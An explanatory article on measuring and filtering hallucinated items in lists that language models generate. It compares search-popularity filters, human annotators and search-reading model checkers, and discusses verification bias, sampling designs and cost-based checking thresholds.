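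An automated checker's verdicts may depend on how it searches. Hu and colleagues compared three models as judges of statements in GPTKB 2.0. Llama 4 Scout used fixed search queries, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own. All three called about 76–84% of the statements true. Llama called 19.9% false and none plausible, while the other two called less than 2% false and between 12% and 19% plausible. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom queries, although the models also differed in ability. On a list of festivals, a checker like Llama would recommend deleting many entries that a checker like the other two would leave open.

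A checker may need a description as well as a name. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 different items called "Faculty of Law", and a search for the name alone would confirm any of them. A description distinguishes them, but Hu and colleagues warn that it can bias the checker, because a language model wrote it.

Niwa and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind in four small Japanese models. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with the passage needed to judge it. This rose to 93% when the model was also given the original question and the full answer, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. Two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, were much less affected. A small model that checks a list should probably be given one name at a time.

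### How often do newer models get it wrong?

Reading search results is still harder than reading the right passage. Niwa and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.31.

| What the model saw with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 |
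| The passage that decided the label | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Both models did much better with web pages than from memory. They lost a few points when they had to find the passage in a longer text, but almost nothing more when they also had to choose among pages. The four smaller models varied much more in how well they chose pages. All the extracts included the deciding passage wherever the annotators had recorded one, so these scores don't measure how hard it is to find the right page in the first place.

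*CIVI* (2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about civic information. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78% correctly. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time each answered 150 of the questions and averaged 93%, compared with Gemini's 77% on the same 150. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. The questions required exact answers, which is harder than deciding whether a festival exists, but the result suggests that a patient person with a search engine can find things a model misses.

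### Does reading the pages make counting them obsolete?

The table summarizes the three checkers. The times are for checking one item at a time, and the human time assumes one minute per judgement, which is the optimistic figure from the earlier cost estimate.

| | Popularity score | Three people from the country | Model that reads search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per item** | About 0.5 cents | About $1 to $7.50 | About 1 cent for simple checkers, more for newer ones |
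| **Time per item** | About a second | Three minutes or more | About 7 to 30 seconds |
| **Does it exist?** | Weak evidence | Good evidence if somebody knows it | Good evidence if reliable pages describe it |
| **Does it belong?** | Almost no evidence | Good evidence for well-known things | Good evidence if the pages mention its origin |
| **Typical errors** | Flags obscure items, passes famous misplaced ones | Rejects unfamiliar items, accepts plausible names | Trusts bad pages, can't settle undocumented items |

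For most items, reading the search results should work better than counting them, and both can start from the same search. Google's API returns extracts along with the estimated total, so the SCALE team probably received some of the text it needed to check all 60,900 candidates, but it used only the total. Niwa and colleagues collected web pages through the same API and found at least one page from an approved source for all but two of their 1,913 claims.

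A model reading the extracts would catch several errors that a count misses. The extracts would place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Results for an invented park with a common name would be about other parks, and results for *Hurricane Season*, attributed to Brit Bennett, would name Fernanda Melchor as the author. News stories debunking Weldborough Hot Springs raise its count but would lower a reader's confidence that it exists.

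Automated reading could also reduce the work for people. Of the 368 GPTKB 2.0 items missing from Wikidata, 35 were not clearly verifiable. If an automated reader did as well as the human check, it would send only those 35 to local annotators, while a rule like SCALE's would send 110, many of them easy to confirm online. The saving would probably be smaller for Ghanaian dishes, because GPTKB 2.0 leans heavily towards well-documented places. It has about 86,000 items linked to the United States and about 1,000 to China.

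A count is still somewhat useful because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement and can show how thin the evidence is. If a model accepts a festival as real because of one convincing page, a person might want to check again when no other site mentions it. But both methods can fail on invented items that other websites have copied, since the copies raise the count and make the item look real to a reader.

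When nothing relevant is online, reading fails just as counting does, because the model has nothing to read. Even when pages exist, they often don't show whether a claim is true. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had an average of nine pages per claim but still labelled 29% of claims as lacking enough information, more than twice the 13% they could refute. Invented dishes should be especially hard to refute, because people rarely publish a page to say that a dish doesn't exist.

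Of the three checkers, only people can confirm that an undocumented soup exists, but most people in the country won't know it. If 20% do, as assumed above, three randomly chosen annotators would keep it on the list about half the time under SCALE's rule. Someone from the right valley would almost certainly recognise it, but the name alone isn't enough to work out which valley that is.

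## How can the hypothesis be tested?

Testing the long-tail hypothesis means comparing the error rates of the head and the tail, but SCALE's annotators judged only the tail.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023), a review of 110 articles, explains that leaving out the unexamined patients makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. For a filter, specificity is the share of good items it leaves alone.

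Research on AI errors can have the same bias. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a hallucination detector on answers about heart disease. An audit confirmed 59 hallucinations, but it covered only questions that a detector had flagged, as the paper acknowledges. The four versions together had therefore caught all 59, and the number of hallucinations in answers to the other questions is unknown. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59, and its true recall may be lower.

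The usual correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, assumes that unexamined patients are like examined ones with the same test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this correction with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
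|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400, so their five cancers suggest about 50 among those 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

For a popularity filter, the formula is

recall = (*F* × *f*) ÷ (*F* × *f* + *U* × *u*)

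where *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and *f* and *u* are the shares of bad items that checkers found in each group. If nobody checks any unflagged items, *u* has no value and the formula gives no answer.

The correction can also go wrong if checkers choose items for reasons that nobody recorded. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 people who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the definitive test. The scan's estimated sensitivity is 97.5% using those 471 alone, 81.9% with the Begg–Greenes correction, and 71.2% with a method that lets doctors' choice of patients depend on the disease itself. The data aren't enough to determine which is right. The scan's precision is 45.7% with or without the Begg–Greenes correction, which is why labels from the tail are enough to estimate precision.

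Choosing items at random avoids this uncertainty. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends giving the definitive test to a random sample of participants and using statistical corrections with caution. If annotators instead picked the odd-looking names from the head of a list, they would probably overestimate the error rate there, and the filter would look worse than it is.

*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) used such a sample in a study of heart screening in Uganda. Nurses screened 11,180 children with handheld ultrasound. Specialists then examined all 522 who screened positive and a random 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative. They found 122 cases of rheumatic heart disease, 24 of them in children the nurses had cleared. Each cleared child in the sample represented about three in the full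 group. Correcting for this lowered the estimated sensitivity from 80.3% to 60.0% (95% interval 46.6% to 73.5%).

### A workable study of a popularity filter

The same design would suit lists of dishes and festivals. Researchers could divide each of SCALE's 203 lists into five popularity bands of 60 items and draw ten at random from each band. They would need 30,450 judgements for the resulting 10,150 items, 44% fewer than SCALE's check could have required. More items in the tail would go unchecked than in SCALE, but researchers could see how the error rate changes with popularity.

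Each band would have 2,030 labelled items across all the lists. The margin would be about 2 percentage points either way for an error rate of 20%, and about 1 point for a rate of 5%. A single country would have only 70 items per band, so its margin for a rate of 20% would be about 9 points. The study could therefore test the hypothesis overall and compare subjects reasonably well, but it could detect only large differences between countries. If many items have a count of zero, they should have their own band, since their order within the list is arbitrary.

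Annotators should answer two questions about each item: whether it exists, and whether it belongs in the list. The filter may work well for invented items and badly for misplaced ones, and a combined figure would hide that. Some answers will be "unsure". Stahlmann and colleagues report that only about a third of the diagnostic studies in one set of reviews adequately reported how they handled inconclusive results. A simple solution is to calculate every result twice, counting the unsure items as good the first time and as bad the second.

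The annotators shouldn't see the popularity scores. The specialists in Uganda didn't know what the nurses had found, and Stahlmann and colleagues warn that a test can look too accurate if its result influences the final diagnosis. That influence is hard to avoid completely when annotators search the web. If they reject a soup because Google finds nothing, their verdict relies on the same evidence as the score, and the filter will look correct even if the soup is real. Asking them to record why they rejected each item would at least let researchers separate those cases.

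Researchers who also want to clean up the tail can check all of it and sample only the head, provided that they weight each item's label by one divided by the item's chance of selection. If annotators check all 90 items in the tail and a random 60 of the 210 in the head, each tail item counts once and each checked head item counts 3.5 times. In simulations, Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, found that two new methods based on this kind of weighting gave results comparable to older corrections.

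The results should include the error rate in each band, precision, recall and the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve shows how many bad items the filter catches, and how many good ones it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item has a lower popularity score than a randomly chosen good one, counting a tie as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Researchers should calculate the area within each list and then average the results, because SCALE's rule never compares a Ghanaian dish with an American one.

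Every figure also needs a confidence interval. One way to get it is to draw whole lists at random, with replacement, recalculate the figure, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results shows how much the figure might change with another set of lists.

Some lists can be checked without annotators because a complete answer already exists. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, uses another model to judge whether each item in a model's list matches one in a reference list. Items without a match count as wrong. This could work for public holidays, but a reference list of dishes would leave out obscure ones. The benchmark would then count real dishes with low popularity scores as errors, which would make the filter seem more accurate than it is.

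### An example with 300 festivals

Suppose a list of 300 festivals contains 30 invented ones, and a filter flags the 90 festivals with the lowest popularity scores for checking. If 21 of those 90 are invented, the filter's recall is 21/30, or 70%, and its precision is 21/90, or 23%. The 210 festivals left unchecked still include nine invented ones, an error rate of 4.3%.

The researchers don't know about those nine. They check the whole tail, find the 21, and then check a random 60 festivals from the head. Their conclusion depends on how many inventions the sample happens to contain.

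| Inventions in the sample of 60 | Chance of this result | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 86% |
| 2 | 28% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 67% |
| 4 | 16% | 60% |
| 5 or more | 8% | 55% or less |

A single festival can change the estimate by more than ten points. Cronin and Vickers reported the same weakness in their cancer example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test. The true area under the curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86.

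If a random sample of 60 festivals from the head contains no inventions, the researchers can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the head is invented. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain no inventions only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. But 5% of 210 is about ten festivals, so the filter's recall could still be as low as about 70%.

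Combining lists solves most of this problem. If all 203 lists were like this one, and annotators checked the whole tail of each list and ten random items from its head, they would find about 87 invented items among the 2,030 head items. The estimated recall would have a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 75%.

### Choosing the cut

SCALE's 30% cut came from a budget. With error rates for each band, a project could instead work out which checks are worth paying for. If checks are always right, an item is worth checking when the chance that it is bad exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss.

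Suppose the 300 festivals fall into ten bands of 30. From least to most popular, the bands contain 10, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 invented festivals. Each check costs $1, the lower of the two earlier estimates for a human checker.

| Cost of a miss | Check bands with an error rate above | Festivals checked | Inventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 25% | 30 | 20 |
| $10 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| $20 | 5% | 150 | 4 |
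| $40 | 2.5% | 270 | 0 |

If a miss costs $10, the 30% cut gives the lowest total cost here, tied with checking the fourth band as well. For a chatbot that might send tourists to a festival that doesn't exist, $40 seems more realistic, and at that cost nearly the whole list is worth checking.

Deleting a real festival has a cost too. If that cost is also $10, deleting a festival without checking it is cheaper than a $1 check only when the festival is more than 90% likely to be invented. Even in the lowest band, only a third of the festivals are invented, so checking them is cheaper than deleting them.

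Checkers who make mistakes also remove real items. In the earlier example, SCALE's lenient rule removed 73% of the flagged inventions but also about 26% of the flagged real items. Suppose a missed invention and a lost real festival each cost $10, and each check costs $1. Before the cost of the check, checking an invention saves $7.30 on average and checking a real festival loses $2.60. Checking therefore saves money only in bands where more than about 36% of the festivals are invented. The lowest band, at 33%, falls just short, so a project with such annotators would do better to leave the list alone or find people who know the region.

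Medical studies often choose a cutoff with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that the index gives both measures equal weight, even though missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. The index has the same drawback for lists, and it also doesn't account for how much work each check takes.

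### Would another signal choose better items to check?

Besides popularity, a project could use other easily collected signals to pick items for checking, such as the round in which an item appeared, whether it reappears in repeated lists, or the model's confidence that it exists. No published study seems to compare these signals on the same list of cultural items, but recent studies give some idea of how well each might work.

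Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies become less accurate as they get longer. The share of facts that were supported fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. To test whether early errors cause later ones, they put a false birth date in the opening sentence of some biographies, but the rest was about as accurate as before. However, accuracy was two to three percentage points lower when they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life than when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts. They concluded that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The same should happen over repeated rounds of asking for festivals from the same country, although the effect in biographies was fairly small.

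Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, used a method closer to SCALE's. They asked ten models to write about or name a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist or poet, and repeated each request for 100 rounds, excluding everyone already named. In 22% of rounds the model gave no new name, usually because it repeated one from the exclusion list. Such failures were far more common in later rounds. A model that has run out of names may therefore repeat old ones instead of inventing new ones, and a program can easily delete repeats.

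The rate of wrong names varied widely between models. Gemini 3 supplied 88 valid people on average in 100 rounds, while 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, were invalid. The invalid names included invented people and real people from other professions. Kirsten and colleagues report the invalid names for each model but not for each round, so it is still unknown how useful the round number is as a signal. SCALE's task was also harder in one respect, because Wikipedia lists thousands of composers but there may not be 300 kinds of Ghanaian clothing to name.

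A model that lists a festival in eight of ten separate attempts is more likely to be drawing on something it learned than a model that lists it once. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write down ten times everything it knew about ancient Babylon. On average, two attempts shared 33% of all the names that appeared in either. The figure was 51% for the most popular quarter of names and 22% for names missing from Wikidata.

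Agreement between repeated attempts may have the same weakness as search popularity, because real but obscure items are also less likely to reappear. Variations in names also cause problems here, because an exact comparison treats "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as different names. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only statements that appear in at least three of ten attempts, but they didn't test whether those statements are more accurate.

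The repeated lists should come from separate conversations, because agreement within one conversation could mean that the model has copied itself. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of the incorrect references from its first answer in later answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. Using several models would avoid this copying, although the five models Churilov tested all invented some of the same package names.

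A program can measure the model's confidence by asking it whether each festival exists and recording the probability it gives to "yes". This takes little compute and needs no search engine, but the model may also give a high probability to festivals it invented. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that misleading patterns that a model has learned undermine methods for detecting hallucinations. For example, a model trained on text about hundreds of Mexican festivals named after saints might give a high probability to another one even if no town holds it.

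The result may also depend on which model wrote the list. *HalluLens* (2025) measured how often models accept invented names as real, and found that each model's results varied with which other model had invented the names, so it used names from three models. A test of confidence on Gemini's festivals should use names that Gemini invented in lists, since names invented elsewhere may be easier or harder to spot.

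Researchers could use the random sample described above to compare all these signals without more human work. They would record each item's search count, round, agreement and confidence, then count the bad items among the 90 that each signal ranks first for checking. They should also compare early-round and late-round items with similar search counts. If the late-round items are worse, the round provides information that popularity doesn't.

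If a project used several signals to decide what to check, the correction must account for all of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests. It uses data from examined people to estimate how many unexamined people with the same test results have the disease, which again requires examining some people with negative results.

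### Using cheap scores to stretch human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number of automatic predictions with a small random sample of human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = average prediction for all items + average of (human label − prediction) in the sample

where a bad item counts as 1 and a good one as 0. The second part measures how far the predictions are off and corrects for it.

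Suppose a model that reads search results checks all 42,630 items that SCALE accepted unseen, and flags 6% of them as bad. Annotators then check a random 2,030 of these items. They judge 5% of the sample to be bad, while the model flags 6.5% of it, so the model's figure is 1.5 points too high. Subtracting this from 6% gives a corrected error rate of 4.5% for all the items.

If the model and the annotators disagree on only 2.5% of the sample, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, rather than the 0.95 from human labels alone. Getting a 0.7-point margin without the model would take about 3,500 labelled items. The estimate stays valid even if the model is often wrong, but a poor model narrows the margin less and can widen it. Later versions of the method reduce this risk by giving weak predictions less weight.

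A search count could also serve as the prediction, once researchers convert it to a probability of error. It would probably help much less than a model that reads the results, because many good items also have low counts. In either case, the human labels have to come from a random sample of the items being predicted, so SCALE's existing labels from the bottom 30% couldn't be used to correct a model's predictions for the other 70%.
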